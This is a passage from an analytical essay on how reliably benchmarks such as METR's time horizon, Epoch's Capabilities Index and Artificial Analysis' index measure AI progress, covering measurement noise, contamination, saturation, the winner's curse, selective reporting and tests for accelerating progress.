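|---|---|---|
| Published estimate after the correction | 11 h 59 min | |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h | 1.7 months |
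| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls by a quarter even though it is credited with successes it didn't have. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Less reliable performance on easy tasks can therefore lengthen a model's measured horizon.

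The adjustment for task lengths addresses a different bias. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. So METR has probably overestimated the length of many tasks with the longest recorded times, which makes the models that can do them look more capable than they are. METR is very unsure how large the correction should be, and could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction for the strongest models.

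Most of the alternatives lower the newest model's horizon, so the published figure was more likely too high than too low. All of them stay within the error bars, which were very wide. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours.

### Why differences between models are easier to measure

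If a suite happens to contain unusually easy four-hour tasks, it flatters every model that can attempt them. That part of the error cancels when one model's horizon is compared with another's. For two models whose errors each have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of

s × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If s is 0.9 doublings and the two models' errors are unrelated, the difference between their horizons is uncertain by 1.3 doublings, more than for either horizon alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the uncertainty falls to 0.64 doublings, or about two and a half months. METR's clarification describes the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller", which suggests a correlation somewhat above one half. Its author thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. A 20% lead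 is about one month of progress.

METR's published intervals can't show how strong the correlation is, because the program draws a fresh set of tasks for each model. To get an interval for the difference between two models, someone would have to draw one set of tasks, fit both models to it, and repeat. Two models with overlapping intervals may therefore still be distinguishable.

Using an ordinary average of the human times would increase measured task lengths by about 25% and lengthen every model's horizon by a similar proportion, with little effect on the slope of the trend. Errors that affect strong models much more than weak ones do not cancel in this way. METR has no human timings for most of its longest tasks. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that if its estimates of how long those tasks take are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much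 progress accelerated in 2025.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability rose at a constant rate, growth in the horizon would seem to speed up as models entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down as they left it.

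*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* takes this worry further, arguing that benchmark data may show which of two models is better but not by how much. This would hardly matter to someone choosing a model, but it matters a great deal for takeoff speed, because nobody can detect acceleration on a scale that only ranks models.

### How Epoch puts models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to provide a scale with equal steps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Besides an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, it gives each benchmark a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The model's predicted score is

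1 / (1 + exp[−a × (C − D)])

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to about 200 models and 40 benchmarks at once.

Suppose one model scores 50% on an old benchmark and 5% on a new one, while a better model scores 95% on the old and 50% on the new. If the slopes are equal, both models' results imply the same difference in difficulty between the benchmarks. That difference can then be used to compare models that took only one of them.

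The predictions would stay the same if every ability and every difficulty rose by ten points, or if all the distances doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models' scores by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. Treating the steps on the scale as equal assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, an assumption Ho and colleagues acknowledge is too simple.

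Epoch's forecast for Claude Fable 5.2 gives a rough idea of the index's error. Its 90% interval implies a standard deviation of 2.9 points, while the simple line through earlier records gives 1.4. If errors in the scores explain the whole difference in variance, they have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A 90% interval for one model would then extend about 4 points either way, or a little over three months at 15 points a year. The equivalent interval for Opus 4.5 on METR's measure extends about six months either way.

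Either those errors are largely shared across models, or the estimate of 2.5 points is too high. Independent errors of that size would scatter the scores around their trend by at least 2.5 points, but the twelve earlier records scattered by only 1.2, though looking only at records also reduces the scatter somewhat. The two published sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are consistent with shared errors, because they differed more in overall level than in the gap between the models.

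In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope, then uses the scores to work out how probable each combination is. It says it switched to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. The comparisons are direct because each combination includes an ability for every model, so the probability that one model is better than another is the total probability of the combinations in which its ability is higher. Suppose two models are 3 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 2.5. The probability that the higher-scoring model is better is 80% if their errors are independent and 97% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, even though each model's separate interval is the same in both cases.

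### GPT-6 Astra and a changing index

Some of the largest changes in a model's measured standing happen when the tester changes the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results from about ten evaluations. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, Artificial Analysis described the model's performance on the index as "similar" to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in launch text reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks*.

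On September 4 Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2 of the index, on which Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol and second to Claude Fable 5.1. By September 9, less than a week after the index had shown no clear improvement, Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol on version 4.3 and tied with Fable 5.1 for first place at 53.

Version 4.2 dropped a set of science questions on which the best models had no room left to improve, and added long office projects and questions about professional documents. Version 4.3 brought in a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 59.1% on it and Sol 39.9%. Terminal-Bench has a 10% weight, so this difference contributes 1.9 points of Astra's 6-point lead. Another 2 points come from how often the model makes up answers, a rate that fell from 92% to 51% and has a 5% weight. Someone who cared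 less about those two measures could reasonably put the lead at 2 points.

Some readers accused Artificial Analysis of altering the index until it matched what people expected. The company said it had spent months preparing the changes and had held them back to keep the index stable through major launches, but that recent progress had made an update urgent. The timing looks awkward, but the index would soon have needed harder tests anyway. Either way, if a forecaster revised on launch day and again five days later, the second revision was a response to a decision about weights and tests.

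Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August with 63 and scored 51 on version 4.3, though the model hadn't changed. Astra scores 57 on a later version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The company estimates from repeated runs that the 95% confidence interval for its index is less than ±1%. That interval covers random variation between runs, which is much smaller than the effect of the choice of tests.

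The choice of individual tasks matters too. The new Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks, and the company runs each three times. If those tasks are a sample of the work people care about, a score of 59% has a standard error of up to six percentage points, and running each task more times would do little to reduce it.

### Test setup, contamination and saturation

Sampling noise is the error from using a limited number of tasks and attempts. Adding tasks would shrink it, but the other main sources of error can remain however many tasks are added.

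How testers run a model can greatly change its score. Models take ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark, through a harness, which is software that passes information and actions between the model and the benchmark. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and close to perfect with a custom adapter. A business that can build its own adapter may care about the higher score, but only the standard score belongs on a trend line with earlier models that used the same harness.

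Less visible settings also affect scores. According to its version history, Artificial Analysis once stopped programs in its SciCode test after 60 seconds and marked slow but correct code as wrong. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds. In August, changing the grading models and updating a test slightly raised scores across the index.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions, or close copies of them, in training. Its score then partly reflects memory. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model fell from 100% to 39% on a computer-security benchmark when the test left out historical vulnerabilities, which a model could have read about. The 61-point drop is probably an upper limit on the effect of contamination, because the new cases may also be harder.

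Contamination can be hard to tell from sampling noise. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, while most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0–50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR suspects that the model is good at this type of problem and that a few tasks had a large influence, which would mean the full-suite score was legitimate but sensitive to which tasks were included.

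A test saturates when a model succeeds at nearly everything in it, which makes the score a less precise measure of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of Epoch's index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath determines a model's ability to within 0.75 points, or less than three weeks of progress, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points, or more than three months.

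The same problem arose when Astra was tested on a suite of questions that models must answer without first writing out any reasoning. Astra nearly saturated the suite, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, a range of almost three doublings. The result was still informative, because the same group had predicted horizons of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, and its best guess for Astra was 15 to 40 minutes. A saturated test can show that a model has passed a level much earlier than expected, even if it can't show how far past it the model is.

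METR's main suite reached this point in the spring of 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR's current position, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

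Models performed less impressively on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon on work that a program can check is therefore weak evidence that models can do a week of work that depends on judgment, and automating AI research would require both kinds of work.

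Longer tasks delay saturation, but timing people on them is expensive, and few people can do them. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* expects that measures with no link to human hours may replace the time horizon. In that case, METR might be able to tell whether next year's AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether its horizon exceeds 200 hours.

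## Which releases and results get noticed

The error estimates for a single model assume that someone picked the model before seeing its score. In practice, people often hear about a model because its score was high. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when whether we hear about a result depends on how striking it is. Record charts keep only the highest scores, companies choose what to publish, and testers and reporters choose what to cover. Most of these choices make progress look faster than it is, but a company that holds back its strongest models can make it look slower.

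### Records and the winner's curse

Suppose five companies release equally able models, and a tester measures each with a standard error of 1.7 ECI points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 158.7 to 164.4, implies an error of about that size. The model with the largest upward error will rank first. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader's score will overstate its ability by about 2 points on average, equivalent to nearly two months of progress at 14 points a year.

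Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

The overstatement grows with the number of contenders, though slowly, and errors that all the models share add nothing to it.

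| Equally able models | Overstatement, independent errors | Months of progress | Overstatement, errors with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.8 | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 1.7 | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 2.2 | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 3.2 points | 2.7 | 1.6 points |

The last column is probably closer to the truth for the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out between April and July 2026 and scored within 1.4 points of one another. If their scores had independent errors of 1.7 points, four equally capable models would be spread over 3.5 points on average. Epoch's intervals also widen as scores get further from GPT-5's, which is fixed at 150, so much of the error is probably in the scale itself.

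The optimizer's curse weakens when the models really differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*. With two models and independent errors, the leader's score is too high by an average of 1.0 points if the models are equal, 0.4 if one is 3 points better, and almost nothing if one is 6 points better.

A constant overstatement in the records raises the whole trend line but doesn't change its slope. The slope is biased only if the overstatement changes over time, as it would if the number of close contenders grew. An increase from two contenders to five over two years would add about half a point to a slope of 14 points a year, even if the contenders' errors were independent.

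The raised line makes ordinary releases look worse than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored about 2 points below Epoch's line in July. Because that line runs through winners, the winner's curse could explain one or two points of the shortfall, and a forecaster should have revised downward by less than the raw residuals implied.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. They drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on that sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over thousands of samples and rescaled it, because each sample had fewer tasks than the full benchmark, to estimate how much luck contributed to the published top score.

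On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of the 173 systems tied for first with 79.2%, and the method estimated the overstatement at 0.9 percentage points. The third-placed system came first in 26% of the resampled rankings, almost as many as either leader. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the seven may have been real improvements, but such a small rise is weak evidence of one. Each record is overstated by roughly the same amount, so the overstatements don't accumulate, and the total rise over the year is much more reliable than the individual steps.

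The largest correction was 3.9 points, on a benchmark with 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked each leader using half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. The leader's original score was off by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.7.

### Outliers that arise by chance

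A single release has a 2.3% chance of landing at least two standard deviations above trend by luck. Among 30 independent releases, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%, so one such result among them is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted the flagship releases of seven large developers since GPT-4 and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025, and 23 in 2026 by mid-July. The chance of at least one lucky two-sigma result was therefore about 17% in 2023 and 42% in 2025, and at the 2026 pace it would be 63% over a full year, so surprises become more common even if the pace of progress stays the same. Segreto attributes much of the increase in releases to more companies competing and each shipping smaller updates.

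Each release also comes with many scores. If thirty releases each report ten benchmark results, about seven of the 300 results would be at least two standard deviations above trend by chance. Scores for the same model tend to rise and fall together, which makes a year with no outliers more likely but also means that outliers come in clusters. Several high scores for one model are therefore weaker confirmation than the same number of independent results would be.

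A forecaster would need a threshold of about 2.9 standard deviations, instead of 2, to keep the chance of any false alarm among 30 releases down to 5%. Claude Fable 5.2 exceeds that threshold with the narrow error from the simple line fit, but not with Epoch's wider prediction interval. Its score was at the upper limit of that 90% interval, and about one record in twenty would be that high even if the trend had not changed. Epoch's list had 13 records before the autumn, and a series of that length has about a 49% chance of including at least one such result.

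### What developers choose to show

How long a company waits between releases affects how large each improvement looks. By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between major releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 days in the first half of 2026. At 14 points a year, a model released after 116 days should gain 4.4 points on its predecessor, and one released after 29 days should gain 1.1. The rate of progress is the same, but the first release looks like a major advance and the second like a minor update. Names have a similar effect, since people tend to compare a model that has a new whole number with the last whole-numbered one, as they did with GPT-5 and GPT-4.

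Companies also choose which scores to publish. Suppose a company runs ten equally informative benchmarks and reports the five on which its model did best compared with the trend. Chance alone would raise the reported average by about 0.74 times the standard deviation between benchmarks. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how the usual launch format allows this and notes that outside testers have reported lower scores than developers on some benchmarks.

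A missing score can have an innocent explanation. The launch reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave out MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests that the best models have nearly saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) says that such gaps are often deliberate, can also result from cost or strategy, and aren't evidence of poor performance. Ho and colleagues estimated each model's ability twice, once from nine benchmarks that developers were likely to optimize for and once from ten that they weren't. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimized for benchmarks or reported them strategically. This is somewhat reassuring about the ECI, although a test with so few benchmarks could miss a modest effect.

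The best-documented case of selective submission concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate vision leaderboard. The software developer Simon Willison adds that the version of Llama 4 that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

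Singh and colleagues estimated by simulation that testing 20 versions would raise the best score by about 50 points. They also ran small experiments on the site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several team members disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

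LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real benefit was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's error bars. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

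Most of the disagreement over size comes from how much scores vary between versions. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. The best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above, so a gain of 11 points implies one of about 5. The simulation's larger spread includes real differences between versions as well as noise in the votes, while LMArena's figure is for noise alone.

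LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the noise, but a company that tries 27 versions will probably find one that the site's voters especially like, and that preference will persist in the fresh votes. The version's lead therefore overstates any improvement in general ability.

### What testers and reporters choose to cover

Independent testers don't share a developer's interest in high scores, but they can't test everything. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR prioritizes models whose results would help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. In May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon, although the Pro version of GPT-5.5 had just set the record on Epoch's index.

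METR's policy is to publish every estimate it considers reliable once the model is public, which helps prevent unremarkable results from being left out. But the strongest models are the hardest to measure because they saturate the test tasks, so estimates for some of them may be missing. A trend fitted to the published estimates would then be too shallow.

Press coverage mostly has the opposite bias. Epoch's table has 58 models released in 2026 up to mid-August, and only four of them set a record. None of the 20 that followed Claude Fable 5 beat it, but headlines rarely report that a model set no record. People also tend to quote the forecasters who predicted a surprising release after it happens.

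### Models that companies hold back

Public scores lag behind companies' unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, who said staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

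If the best internal model is ahead of the best public one, the public record understates the current level of AI. With a four-month lead and progress of 15 points a year, it understates the level by 5 points. The lead affects the measured rate of progress only if it is changing. If it grows by some fraction of a month every month, the public rate is lower than the true rate by the same fraction.

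For example, suppose true progress stays at 15 points a year while the lead of internal models over public ones grows from two months to six over one year. Public scores rise only 10 points that year. If the companies then release their backlog and the lead falls back to two months within half a year, public scores rise at a rate of 25 points a year during that period. Someone watching only public scores would see a slowdown and then a sharp acceleration, even though the rate of progress inside the companies stayed the same.

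Public scores in 2026 were weak in July and very strong in November. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic described Model 2 as an exploratory version and a smaller advance than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so delayed releases probably explain only part of the pattern. Even after a release, the public may get less than the full model. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

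News about internal models can also lead people to expect too much. A 5-point lead corresponds to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, and a model with that lead could easily seem "far more powerful" to people who use both models. Insiders would then describe a large gap even if progress were exactly on trend and the lead were normal. The employees who talk to reporters may also be more worried than their colleagues. People also count the same progress twice if they revise their beliefs when they hear about an internal model and again when the company releases it.

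A growing gap is ambiguous too. It could mean that companies are moving faster or that they are waiting longer to release, and only the first is evidence about takeoff. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, the delay between insiders and the public may grow or shrink, and two months of delay could represent far more progress during an intelligence explosion. Even at a steady 30 points a year, lengthening the delay from two months to four would widen the gap from 5 points to 10.

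Testing internal models on a fixed schedule would help distinguish the two. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a set four-week window, regardless of what they were releasing at the time. METR ran a second exercise from August to October. Participation in the first was voluntary, and any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so a company with something to hide could still have stayed out of the sample.

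### Correcting for selection

The simplest remedy is to decide which models count before seeing their scores. A forecaster might take the latest flagship from each of five named companies at the end of every quarter and average their scores. The average would be lower than the record, but lucky and unlucky errors would partly cancel, and a company couldn't add data points by releasing more often. The drawback is that a real breakthrough at one company would raise the average only a fifth as much as the record. Epoch has also tried other rules for choosing data points.

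Forecasters should count unremarkable releases too, but give more weight to those that had a real chance of setting a record. Most of the 20 models that failed to beat Fable 5 were cheaper or smaller and had little chance of doing so, so their failure is almost no evidence about the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did have a real chance, which makes their failure more informative. Forecasters who write down in advance which releases could plausibly set a record will notice when one doesn't.

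Extreme scores also need shrinkage, which means moving them part of the way back towards the trend. If T is the standard deviation of models' true abilities around the trend and E is the standard deviation of the measurement error, the best estimate of a model's true residual is the measured one multiplied by

T² / (T² + E²)

Epoch's first twelve reasoning records have a variance of about 1.44 around their line. If errors have a correlation of 0.75 between models, the part of the 1.7-point error that the models don't share has a variance of about 0.72, or half the total. The other half would then reflect real differences between models, so Fable 5.2's residual of 6.1 points shrinks by half, to about 3.

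A forecaster who shrinks every score correctly has already corrected for the winner's curse and shouldn't correct for it again. The amount of shrinkage should vary between models, since a score based on four benchmark results has a larger error than one based on twenty. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to product experiments at Meta and reports that adjusting the shrinkage to each experiment reduced bias more than existing methods did.

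### Why outliers still deserve attention

Shrinking residuals by a fixed fraction assumes that true abilities follow a bell curve around a stable trend. If the trend occasionally breaks, the largest residuals are the most likely to reflect real differences in ability, so halving them is a mistake.

OpenAI's o1-mini was the first sign of the largest change in the record, but its score was still inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval for models without reasoning. Someone who ignored every score inside the interval would have dismissed it and waited three months for the next record-setter, o1, which scored well above the interval. A three-month delay is tolerable at that pace of progress but could be a large part of a fast takeoff.

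Breaks in the trend have been rare. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 counts one clear break in about five years, with the arrival of reasoning models, and a second, more arguable one with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Segreto counted 67 flagship releases over a period that includes both, so the chance that any given release begins a break is about 1.5% if only the first counts and 3% if both do. Suppose a release that begins a break has a 50% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above trend, against 2.3% for any other release. Seeing such a score then raises the probability that the release begins a break to about 25% in the first case and 40% in the second.

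Those who say people overreact are right that most outliers of this size are luck, even on the higher figure. Their opponents can reply that one result has made a break more than ten times as likely as before. The best immediate response is to retest the model on new tasks, which removes the luck in the original choice of tasks.

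## Whether successive releases show progress speeding up

Retesting a model can show whether its score was luck, but detecting a lasting increase in the rate of progress takes several releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that steady and accelerating progress fit METR's results equally well. Both findings can be right, because Epoch compared the periods before and after reasoning models appeared, while the reanalysis of METR's data mostly covered the period after.

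### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

If METR's time horizon doubles at regular intervals, it is growing exponentially and follows a straight line on a log scale. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential and the line bends upward. At launch, five points on the ECI corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so a straight line on the index means roughly exponential growth in the horizon.

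Steady and accelerating growth look alike at first. Suppose the time horizon now doubles every four months. At that constant rate, it doubles 3 times in one year, 6 times in two years and 9 times in three. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, it doubles about 3.4, 8.7 and 22 times over the same periods, and becomes infinite after 40 months. The difference after one year, 0.4 doublings, is less than half the standard error of METR's estimate for a single model. After three years, the horizon is thousands of times longer with accelerating growth.

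### How Epoch tested for acceleration

Epoch used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What happens to the slope |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Stays constant |
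| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Changes once, along with a jump in level |
| Line with at most one bend | Changes once, if the data justify a bend |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises at a pace that depends on the fitted power |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
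| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a definite date |

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the errors in its predictions for later dates, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Before comparing the curves, Epoch chose the average error over the following six months as its main measure.

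Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can make progress appear to speed up. One version used only models that set a record on release. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The last two gave every day a score, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight lines prevent many small releases in a short period from looking like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions held in all four versions.

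The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best across the three measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The three results are not fully independent, because the ECI also includes mathematics benchmarks such as FrontierMath, but the time horizon uses separate data from METR's tasks.

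Someone forecasting in the summer of 2024 could not have used the winning description, because OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models until that September. The description summarizes what happened well, but it is little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted the change. The label also combines several changes. Over the same few months, companies expanded reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power to answer each question, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch's test can't separate their effects.

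An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a 90% acceleration on the index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. The April date is weak evidence for an earlier cause. In Epoch's later data, the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, and the two would meet in February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that requires the lines to meet would therefore show a jump in September as a bend several months earlier.

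The uneven difficulty that Fithian found in METR's tasks could explain part of the acceleration in the time horizon, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. The unevenness makes steady improvement look like a speed-up when horizons are between 2 and 30 minutes. The best models had passed that range by early 2025, when their horizons were about an hour. If this were the main cause, growth should then have slowed, but it stayed fast. The ECI, which doesn't use human completion times, also sped up.

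### Where acceleration did not appear

A single straight line fitted WeirdML best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML may depend on skills that companies have not been training for, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

WeirdML scores also rise slowly with ability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Near the middle of the range, an error of three percentage points is equivalent to 1.5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 0.6 on ARC-AGI. So the exception is real but weak, and one benchmark with a short record can't show that progress outside mathematics and software continued on its earlier trend.

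Epoch gives a better reason for caution, which is that the three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers to these problems, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much, or at all. This matters for takeoff speed because parts of AI research, such as choosing which experiments to run, are hard to check.

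Even easily checked skills improve unevenly. In Lee's breakdown of GPT-6 Astra's score, the model performed like one with an overall ECI of 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but like one with 164 on software benchmarks. That 6-point gap equals about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead on software, at 167. A general acceleration should eventually improve performance in both areas.

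Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is evidence of how capable the models are now, but almost no evidence of how fast they are improving, because they could be improving quickly on such work and still fall short. Detecting an acceleration on this work would take graded scores from several generations of models on the same tasks.

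### Why METR's data fit four different futures

The reanalysis of METR's data used the individual successes and failures of models up to GPT-5.2. METR treats tasks of the same length as equally hard, but the reanalysis estimated a separate difficulty for each task, with longer tasks harder on average. It then fitted four trends to the models' ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that eventually levels off. All four predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well.

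Their forecasts were not. The table gives the average dates, with 95% intervals, at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and then 125 years of human work. The author links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

| Path | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
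| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold. The straight line implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, so the data determine the recent slope fairly well. But the straight line and the quadratic reach the first threshold ten months apart and the second 31 months apart. The true uncertainty is larger, because the analysis had to treat METR's task lengths as exact.

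The analysis also fits a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. The estimated date stayed close to the starting assumption, which means METR's results contained almost no information about it. The power law could have bent either way but bent upward, so the data do lean against a slowdown. But the claim that METR's chart proves the horizon is about to shoot up rests mostly on the choice of curve.

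A METR employee pointed out in the comments that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best. When the author refitted the curves with the older models included, the four scores were even closer together, but the longer record had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The author did not try two lines with a break between them, the kind of model that did best in Epoch's study.

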